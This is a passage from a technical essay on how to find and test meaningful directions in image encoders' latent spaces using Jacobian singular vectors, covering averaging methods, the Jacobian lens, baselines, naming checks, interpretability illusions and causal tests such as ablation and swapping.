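Naming vectors by hand is tedious for more than a few images, since giving ten people curly hair would mean searching through the vectors of all ten photographs. Park and colleagues instead find the curly-hair vector v once and take its partner u. For each new photograph, they project u onto the span of that photograph's 50 u vectors and convert the result back into a change to its noisy image. They compare directions among the features because they assume ordinary angles are meaningful there, an assumption they don't make for noisy images.

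The transferred directions consistently made the intended change at the very start of denoising, when the image is almost pure noise. The results were less satisfactory once 40% of the noise schedule had passed. Park and colleagues also computed the average geodesic distance between the u subspaces of 15 samples. Consistent with these results, the distance was smallest at the start and grew as the images took shape.

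Directions found at the start of denoising made coarse changes, such as to age or species, while those found later changed details such as facial expression. Directions for expression therefore seem to come from the stage where transfer worked less well. This is only suggestive for the 2024 face encoder, which has no denoising stages.

Park and colleagues also compared data sets. Subspaces from different stages of denoising were more alike in a model trained on aligned faces than in one trained on ImageNet's varied photographs. The experiment didn't test whether two aligned faces share more directions than two ImageNet pictures do. I expect they do, since the eyes and mouth are in the same place in every aligned face.

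Another of their controls supports comparing subspaces instead of single vectors. Moving a noisy image in a random direction distorted the picture. When they first projected that direction onto the span of the top 50 v vectors, the same move made clean, meaningful changes, such as a different pose. So an arbitrary mixture of the leading vectors was enough for a sensible edit. The published examples don't show whether individual singular vectors give purer changes than such mixtures.

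In a text-to-image model, the directions depend on the prompt as well as the image. When Park and colleagues computed them with the prompt "lion", all the leading vectors made the picture more like a lion. Across 50 captions, similar captions gave similar subspaces, and this pattern was clearest early in denoising. Comparisons of directions between images in such a model should therefore use the same prompt.

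### Averaging JJᵀ over a data set

To get one set of directions for many images, we can average JJᵀ over them and take the eigenvectors of the result. Reversing the sign of any u leaves JJᵀ unchanged, so we don't need to align signs across images. A little random noise in an image spreads its code with covariance proportional to JJᵀ, so the leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions in which the codes spread most, averaged over the images.

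Images with large Jacobians can dominate the average. Suppose the encoder responds only along z₁ at 10% of images, with a singular value of 10, and only along z₂ at the other 90%, with a singular value of 2. The average then has eigenvalues 0.1 × 10² = 10 for z₁ and 0.9 × 2² = 3.6 for z₂, so z₁ ranks first even though the encoder responds along it at only 10% of images. Averaging the projection matrices UₖUₖᵀ avoids this. With k = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.1 for z₁ and 0.9 for z₂, the fractions of images at which each direction has the largest singular value.

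Both averages discard the v vectors, so a direction can have a large eigenvalue even if it is sensitive to smiles in some pictures and to lighting in others. The averages can also have higher rank than the Jacobian at any single image. In the last example, the encoder responds to only one direction at each image, but the average has rank two.

### Fitting one linear map to the encoder

Another option is to approximate the whole encoder by a single matrix and decompose that. Santamaria and colleagues did this for the encoders of five image generators. They put the images in the columns of a matrix X and their codes in the columns of Z, then computed M = ZX†, where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. Of all matrices, M predicts the codes from the images with the smallest squared error. Unlike a Jacobian, M maps input changes that never occur in the data to zero, because X† does.

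M can differ from the average Jacobian. Suppose an encoder cubes a single input that is always 1 or −1. A straight line through the origin with slope 1 fits the data perfectly, but the derivative at both points is 3. If the input instead had a standard normal distribution, the best slope and the average derivative would both be 3, because Stein's lemma makes the two equal for normally distributed inputs. Photographs are not normally distributed, so a direction from M describes how codes vary across the data set and may not describe how the encoder responds near any one image.

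The brightness and opposed-colour patterns among the singular vectors appeared with both 16 × 16 patches and 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, so they don't depend on one patch size. However, the published pictures order the vectors by how much colour they contain, so they show that the encoders have colour directions but not that colour ranks above everything else.

The fit also varied a lot. Santamaria and colleagues replaced each encoder with its linear version, kept the real decoder, and scored how well the output matched the real model's. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the error is as large as the output. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for the 64 × 64 images. For the small patches used for the main pictures, they averaged 0.40 and fell to −0.03 for Stable Diffusion 3. I would put more weight on the results for the larger images.

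Their traversals stayed clean only for small offsets. This doesn't test these singular vectors, because each traversal shifted one latent channel instead of moving along u. Still, we'd roughly expect a global direction to give clean edits only over a short range, since it can be right on average without following the curve of the codes at any particular image.

A direction can also affect the same attribute at different points, but by different amounts. To edit colours during generation, Santamaria and colleagues built a colour basis for each model from the responses of seven reference objects. The same step along this basis changed the colour by different amounts depending on the starting colour, so they trained a small network to choose the step size. Colour is probably an easy case, because adding the same offset everywhere in the code can tint the whole picture, whereas a smile involves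 only part of the image and its position varies.

### Averaging Jacobians and the Jacobian lens

We can also average J itself, which keeps the link between input and output directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this for language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector that its layers update in turn. They computed how a small change to this vector at a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

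The lens multiplies a vector from the middle layer by the averaged Jacobian and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show what the vector makes the model more likely to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model named soccer.

The Jacobian lens reads activations by applying the whole averaged Jacobian to a vector the model has produced. Unlike an SVD traversal, it doesn't pick out a singular vector, step along it or decode the result. Gurnee and colleagues do change activations in other experiments, and replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made the model answer rugby. But there is one such direction per token, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that each is a weighted mixture of the averaged Jacobian's right-singular vectors.

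Their reason for averaging applies to image encoders too. A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how that text uses it. Averaging keeps what the texts have in common. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for the lens to beat two earlier methods at recovering concepts that the model had to work out but didn't say. More texts helped only modestly. A mean and a median over texts gave similar results, even though some individual Jacobians were unusually large. These results suggest that an average doesn't need much data, but Gurnee and colleagues tested the words that the lens recovers, not the stability of its singular vectors.

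The SVD of an averaged Jacobian can be very different from the SVDs of the individual Jacobians. The table shows three small cases. In the first two, the data set has two equally common kinds of image, each with a diagonal Jacobian. In the third, the input is an angle and the code moves around a circle of radius 1.

| Jacobians in the data set | Singular values at each point | Singular values of the average J | Square roots of the eigenvalues of the average JJᵀ |
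|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal (3, 1) and diagonal (1, 3) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| diagonal (1, 3) and diagonal (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| tangents to a circle, at all angles | 1 | 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

In the first row, every image has a clear leading direction, but neither average has one. In the second row, the strongest response changes sign between the two kinds of image, so it cancels in the average of J but not in the average of JJᵀ. For the circle, the average of J is zero, and the average of JJᵀ shows the plane of the circle but no preferred direction within it.

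This also happens in real networks. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* takes 768 Jacobians from each of four open language models, using eight positions in each of 96 texts, including news, poems and computer code. It plots the top 100 singular values and the subspaces of the top 100 vectors in two dimensions, and finds that the average Jacobian can differ grossly from the individual ones. We therefore shouldn't describe the leading vector of an averaged Jacobian as the typical leading vector.

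The paper shows that, for an input direction v, the length of the averaged response (the mean of Jv over contexts) is the average length of Jv multiplied by a coherence between 0 and 1. The coherence is high when v moves the output the same way in every context. For language models, there is a further factor for agreement between token positions. A direction can therefore rank first because the encoder responds to it strongly or because it responds consistently. For example, if v moves the code by (3, 0) at half the images and by (0, 3) at the others, the average length is 3, but the mean movement is (1.5, 1.5), with length 2.12, so the coherence is 0.71.

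The ranking can therefore change with the data alone. In a toy experiment from the same paper, small transformers learned to track two hidden states, one that stayed fixed until it reset at random and one that kept rotating. Making the fixed state last longer moved its direction from second place to first. The theory predicted the point where the two directions swapped places exactly for an ideal predictor, and to within about 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the trained networks.

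We can compute a similar coherence for a latent direction u of an image encoder. At each image, Jᵀu is the pattern of pixel changes that moves the code along u fastest. The coherence is the length of the average pattern divided by the average length of the patterns. A high value is good evidence that u responds to the same pixels throughout the data set. A low value is harder to interpret, because a smile occupies different pixels depending on where the face is in the photograph, so the patterns could cancel even if u always corresponded to a smile. Aligned portraits reduce this problem. For other photographs, it is safer to average JJᵀ, which compares directions in the latent space, and then look at the patterns Jᵀu one image at a time.

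## Testing what a traversal shows about the representation

Someone who looks at a traversal and writes "u₂ is the smile direction" is making several claims. If we encode the decoded pictures again, their codes should lie along u₂. Moving along u₂ should change the smile more cleanly than moving along an arbitrary direction. The change should also be a smile and not, say, a mouth opening. The writer may also mean that a classifier built on the code relies on smiles, which a traversal can't show. Each claim needs its own test because any of them can be false while the others are true.

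### Decoding a step and encoding it again

We encode the decoded pictures again to test whether the encoder detects the change in them. Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the decode-encode map and z = f(x). We compute Δ = h(z + αu_d) − h(z), subtracting h(z) rather than z because reconstruction is rarely exact. The fraction of the step recovered along u_d is r = u_dᵀΔ/α. The length of the component of Δ orthogonal to u_d, divided by |α|, measures leakage into other directions. A perfect result is r = 1 with no leakage.

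If r and the leakage are both near 0, the step has almost no effect on the re-encoded code, either because the decoder ignored it or because the encoder doesn't respond to what the decoder changed. A large leakage means that the step changes the code along other axes. Suppose the Jacobian of h has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and we have named the first axis "tint" and the second "expression". A unit step along the expression axis comes back as (0.9, 0.1). The picture has changed, but the encoder represents the change almost entirely as a change in tint.

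*Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning*, a November 2026 study, reports the most detailed measurement of this kind. Its autoencoder turns functions, such as the velocity field of a fluid, into codes of 128 numbers, and was trained only on synthetic formulas. The researchers fitted three overlapping groups to the eigenvalues of the decode-encode Jacobian at many codes. About 28% of the eigenvalues were at 0, 46% were centred on 1.11, and 25% were spread around 0.35. If we count a direction as surviving when its eigenvalue exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, a median of 68 of the 128 directions around a code survived. The lost directions differed from one code to the next, so no direction was useless everywhere. We therefore have to run the test at the same image as the traversal.

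These figures also give a baseline for r. For a small step in a random direction, the average r equals the average eigenvalue, about 0.46 × 1.11 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.6. In that model, a singular vector with r = 0.6 would do no better than the average random direction, even though more than half of the step came back.

A value below 1 is normal. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* argues that weight decay, narrow codes and training on corrupted inputs tend to make decode-encode maps contract, pulling nearby codes together. Many networks contract even before training. In the linear β-VAE, a real factor whose variance is twice the effective noise keeps only half of its step. A fair reference is therefore the same measurement on a real difference, for which we take the code z′ of a similar photograph and compare h(z′) − h(z) with z′ − z. If real differences keep 80% of their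 length and u_d keeps 75%, I would call that a pass.

### Comparing with other directions

A clean series of decoded images is weak evidence about what the representation encodes, because a good decoder can produce one along almost any direction. In the operator-learning study, the researchers rotated codes by arbitrary angles and flipped the sign of individual code values. The decoded fields changed shape but stayed coherent.

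We should compare directions at equal decoded changes, because a bigger change is easier to see. For each direction, we adjust α until the decoded image has moved a fixed distance from the starting reconstruction. A perceptual distance is better for this than plain pixel distance, which can treat a barely visible tint and a drastic change to the mouth as equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every colour value in a 256 × 256 photograph by 0.02 gives the same pixel distance as shifting the values in a 40 × 20 patch around the mouth by 0.18. If a direction needs a step far beyond the range of real codes to reach the fixed distance, we should report that instead of showing the picture.

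Random directions are the simplest baseline, but its strength depends on how we draw them. If the codes vary in only a few dimensions, a direction drawn uniformly from all 700 lies mostly where real codes don't vary, which makes it a weak baseline. Drawing from a normal distribution with the covariance of the codes gives a stronger one. Random mixtures of the leading u vectors are stronger still, and comparing against them tests whether the individual vectors are meaningful beyond the subspace they span.

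We also have to account for how many vectors we looked at. If we would label 4% of random directions "expression", the chance of finding at least one among five random directions is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. We should therefore compare the best of five singular vectors with the best of five random directions.

PCA of the codes is a harder test, because it also finds directions along which the codes vary. If it gives equally clean traversals, we don't need the Jacobian. But PCA can miss features that account for little of the variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear, and did so perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for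 only about 5%, so the top principal components showed clusters for the linear feature alone. A singular vector might beat PCA by finding a feature like the nonlinear one, and a direction isn't important just because it matches PCA.

### The untrained encoder

The last baseline tests whether training the encoder made any difference. It comes from research on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps throughout, so their maps could not explain what the network had learned. Maps from two other methods, one that multiplies the gradient by the input and one that sums gradients along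 a path, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the outline came from the photograph.

Plain gradients passed the test, and the rows of an encoder's Jacobian are plain gradients, so there is some reason to expect its singular vectors to depend on training as well. The risk in a traversal comes from the decoder. One trained only on faces will tend to turn any nearby code into a face, which can make a direction look meaningful, just as the photograph made the saliency maps look meaningful.

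To run the test, we freeze an untrained encoder of the same design and train a new decoder on its codes, because the original decoder can't decode them. We then traverse the untrained encoder's leading u vectors. If the traversals score as well as the trained encoder's, the architecture, the photographs and the decoder are enough to explain the result. Adebayo and colleagues' other check, retraining on shuffled labels, has no direct equivalent for an autoencoder because it uses no labels.

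The untrained encoder will probably produce structured directions rather than noise. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance, though these differed strongly from the dimensions of trained networks. I suspect that an untrained encoder's leading directions often change colour or brightness. If so, a direction that changes an image's tint is much weaker evidence of learning than one that changes a facial expression.

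Features can also score high for interpretability without much learning, as studies of sparse autoencoders show. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal state into a few active features at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from untrained language models can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those from trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held part of the sparse autoencoder itself at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.72. However, the version that only had to stay near its random starting point could still learn a fair amount, because its vectors could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a synthetic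 test with 3,200 known features, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that the directions are right.

Outperforming an untrained encoder is only a minimum requirement for a direction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that saliency methods can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' checks and still be useless for a later task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that randomizing a network from the top down has known shortcomings and uses it only as a supplementary check.

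### Checking the name

Once a direction does better than its baselines, we can test whether its name is accurate. In the proposed rerun of the face experiment, we would score the decoded faces with attribute classifiers and check how every score changes, not just the one for the named attribute. CelebA's labels include "smiling", "mouth slightly open" and "high cheekbones", which tend to occur together. If a step raises the first two scores equally, "opens the mouth" is as good a name as "smile". We could settle this with a classifier trained on equal numbers of open-mouthed and closed-mouthed smiles. The name passes if the named attribute changes a lot, the change grows steadily with α, and little else changes.

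With 40 attributes and the usual 5% threshold, about two will seem to change by chance. It is safest to choose a direction's name from one set of images and test it on another. Classifiers can also react to details that people can't see, so it helps to use a second classifier with a different design.

People can also test the name, provided they don't know which method produced each traversal. One group describes each traversal in a few words. A second group sees each description with five traversals and picks the one it fits. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time, so the probability of 13 or more correct matches in 40 independent trials by chance is about 4%. If the second group can't match the descriptions, the names are little help in understanding the directions, even if the first group was confident in them.

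Data with known factors allow a more exact test. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on images of single shapes with controlled attributes such as size, colour and position. They knew which directions in the model's input controlled these attributes and tried to recover those directions from gradients.

| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
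|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Recall is the share of the true subspace that the recovered one covers, and precision is the share of the recovered subspace that lies in the true one. The circle's precision is low because its recovered subspace has two extra dimensions. A recall of 0.968 means that it covers about 5.8 of the 6 true dimensions, and 5.8 out of 8 recovered dimensions gives a precision of about 0.73. The same scores work for an encoder. We render each image twice, changing one factor slightly, and subtract the two codes to get that factor's true direction. Then we compare the span of these directions with the span of the leading u vectors. To check the name given to a single vector u_d, we take the cosine between u_d and the true direction of the named factor. These checks don't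 use the decoder, but a good score on drawn shapes doesn't guarantee a good score on photographs.

If a direction is named correctly, it should often have the same effect on other images. The operator-learning study tested this with directions taken from pairs of examples rather than from an SVD. The researchers encoded two versions of a field that differed by one operation, such as a blur, and subtracted the codes. Adding the difference to the code of an unrelated field blurred that field as well. All six such directions transferred. Subtracting one had the opposite effect, such as sharpening instead of blurring, although neither example had shown sharpening. The evidence consists of sample pictures. Edits that moved a structure did not transfer. By analogy, a smile in aligned portraits might transfer better than a turn of the head. A direction that fails to transfer may still be right at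 the original image, since local directions can change from point to point.

The test images should also come from more than one source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron could seem to have one clear meaning in one collection of text and a different one in another, partly because each collection covered only a narrow range of possible sentences. CelebA likewise covers a narrow range of possible faces. In celebrity portraits, smiling and posing for a camera may almost always occur together, so separating them would require other kinds of photographs.

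### What the method misses

An encoder can store a feature almost perfectly yet barely respond to small changes in it. Suppose one code number is tanh(10x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. It is almost exactly 1 at x = 1 and almost exactly −1 at x = −1, so it gives the sign of x nearly without error. But the function has saturated at x = 1, where its slope is only about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the feature's direction would rank last among the singular vectors. At x = 0 the slope is 10, and the same direction could rank first. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope from that value gets zero.

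Saturation is a practical concern because most units in the 2011 contractive encoder were saturated. One remedy, which saliency researchers also use, is to average the derivative along a path. The average slope of tanh(10x) between x = −1 and x = 1 is almost exactly 1. For an encoder, the average Jacobian along the straight line from x to x′, multiplied by x′ − x, equals f(x′) − f(x). So instead of computing derivatives, we can subtract the codes of two images that differ in the feature.

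Categories cause a similar problem. Realistic photographs rarely show anything between a face with glasses and a face without them, so the codes of the two kinds of face may form separate clusters. The Jacobian at a face describes only small movements within that face's cluster. If the clusters are equally large, their centers are 10 apart, and each has variance 1 in every direction, the variance of all the codes along the line between the centers is 26. PCA would find the direction of that line as its first component, but the direction might not be among the leading u vectors at any face.

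A traversal can also miss a feature because x doesn't have it. With ReLU units, the part of the encoder that responds to glasses may be inactive for a face without glasses, so its derivative is zero. We would have to start from a face with glasses to see how the code represents their tint or shape.

When a feature combines several properties, the Jacobian at an input shows only how the feature responds to small changes near that input. Suppose a code number equals ab, where a and b are each near 1 or −1, so that its sign records whether the two agree. At (a, b) = (1, 1), it rises when either a or b rises. At (1, −1), it rises when b rises but falls when a rises. The pictures at these two points would suggest different names for the feature, and neither name would describe agreement between a and b.

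The code may therefore encode expression even if we find no expression direction among the leading u vectors. A better test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the codes. A probe would easily predict the sign of x from tanh(10x).

### Sensitivity to changes that never occur

A direction can also rank first because of a change v₁ that never occurs in real photographs. Like v₁, an adversarial attack is a small change with a large effect, altering an image almost invisibly to make a network fail.

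Encoders are vulnerable to such attacks. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of autoencoder, including a β-VAE trained on CelebA and a masked autoencoder. They searched for small pixel changes that distorted the code or the reconstruction as much as possible. Earlier attacks had often made the models look too robust because gradients shrank when passing back through layers with tiny singular values. The team found more damaging changes by combining distortions from several layers, especially for the two models whose gradients shrank most.

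They note that, to first order, such attacks tend to exploit directions with large singular values. This is a good reason to distrust v₁, but it doesn't prove that a given v₁ is off the data manifold. They didn't compare their attacks with the encoder's singular vectors or check whether the altered images could occur in real data.

A traversal can fail to reveal the problem. In the earlier example with the altered encoder, v₁ is almost entirely a change in the third input number, which is zero in all the data. Yet a step along u₁ changes the first output number, which varies in real data, and the decode-encode test gives r = 1 with no leakage.

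To detect this, we need to look at v_d itself. Speckle is a warning sign when v_d is displayed as a picture. A better measure is the fraction of its squared length that lies in the tangent space, ‖Qᵀv_d‖², where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. In the altered example, this fraction is about 0.7%, a clear failure. We can estimate Q from the decoder or, to avoid relying on the decoder, from small shifts, rotations and lighting changes of real photographs. The estimate from photographs will miss some real changes, so a low fraction is less conclusive with it. For a random v_d in 19,200 dimensions and a Q with 50 columns, the fraction would average 0.26%, so 20% is far above chance but still leaves most of v_d's squared length outside the tangent space.

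A decoder can output a plausible face from a code that no photograph would produce, so realistic output doesn't rule the problem out. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) gave random pixels to autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. When the codes were short, the reconstructions often looked like digits, but the eigenvalues of the decode-encode Jacobian were frequently quite different from those at real digits. Agarwala et al. infer that the codes were different too, though this inference is loose because the Jacobians of their ReLU networks can change abruptly between neighbouring points.

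A related problem became known as an interpretability illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that changing a language model's state along a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. The same could happen in a decoder. Suppose a code stores the smile in two numbers, a and c, and the decoder uses only c. A third number, b, is zero for every real photograph, but the decoder would draw a smile if b rose. The diagonal between a and b then looks like a smile direction, because smiling faces have higher values along it, due to a, and moving along it makes the decoder draw a smile, due to b. But for real photographs, the decoder uses c to draw the smile.

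To test whether a traversal along u_d shows what the representation encodes, we can split u_d into the part along which real codes vary and the part along which they don't, then decode each part separately. If only the second part changes the picture, the direction fails the test.

Researchers disagree about how common such illusions are. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the original definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. Splitting the step is a useful check whichever side is right, because it shows which part produces the picture.

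### Whether a later model uses the direction

Even a direction that passes every test so far may have no effect on a later model. A traversal shows how the decoder responds, but a classifier that takes the same code may respond differently. The 2011 digit classifier became more accurate when training made it less sensitive to the encoder's leading directions.

Probes also can't show whether a later model uses a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use what a probe can decode. To find out, we have to change the encoder's output and see whether the later model's output changes.

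In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's internal representation of each word. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words and compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

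| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest answer | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well from a layer of BERT, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. BERT apparently didn't use it at that layer, though it may have used it earlier. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the drop in performance after removal, although six is a small sample.

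For an encoder, we can remove u_d by setting every code's component along it to the average value. The removal should be complete, so that a new probe can no longer find the property, and selective, so that other properties stay intact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes both requirements as established practice. Removing one direction will often not be enough, because the code may hold the same information elsewhere. If removing u_d lowers a smile classifier's accuracy much more than removing a random direction with the same variance, and barely affects a hair-colour classifier, then the smile classifier uses u_d. If accuracy falls equally on both tasks, the removal has only damaged the code.

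The two requirements can be hard to meet together. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for spatial information in two models that process text and images, and probes detected it in both. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had a strong, selective effect. In BAGEL, intervening on neither one direction nor a larger set had a selective effect, and the study concludes that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

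Swapping is an alternative to removal. We take two photographs of the same person, one neutral and one smiling, with codes z and z′. We give the classifier z + u_d u_dᵀ(z′ − z), which copies only the component along u_d from the smiling photograph. We don't need to choose α, because the step comes from a real difference between two codes. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) includes two controls that are useful here: a step that changes nothing and a step towards the wrong target.

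Swapping the whole code gives a necessary reference for the size of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. If swapping the whole code raises the smile score by 0.6 and swapping u_d alone raises it by 0.9, then swapping the rest of the code must lower it by about 0.3, so the larger effect doesn't mean that u_d represents smiles better than the whole code does.

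Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. In a language model processing film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping one trained direction, just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead. Singular vectors aren't trained to have a large effect on a classifier, so this cause doesn't apply directly. But researchers who try fifty singular vectors and publish the one with the most dramatic effect are also selecting for a large effect.

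### What to report

- The image and how you chose it, the encoder layer, the input units, and the singular values on both sides of any cut.
- The number of directions you examined, with the uncorrected pictures for all of them, including those that show nothing.
- The returned fraction r and the leakage for u_d, for random directions, and for differences between real codes.
- A picture of v_d and the fraction of it that lies in the estimated tangent space.
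- Scores for u_d, random directions, PCA and an untrained encoder at equal decoded change, with the distance measure you used.
- How you chose the name, which separate images you tested it on, every attribute that changed, and the results of blind matching.
- The other images at which you tried the direction, and what happened there.
- For any feature you say is missing, the accuracy of a probe trained to find it.
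- For any claim about a later model, the effect of removing or swapping u_d, next to the effects of a random direction and of the whole code.
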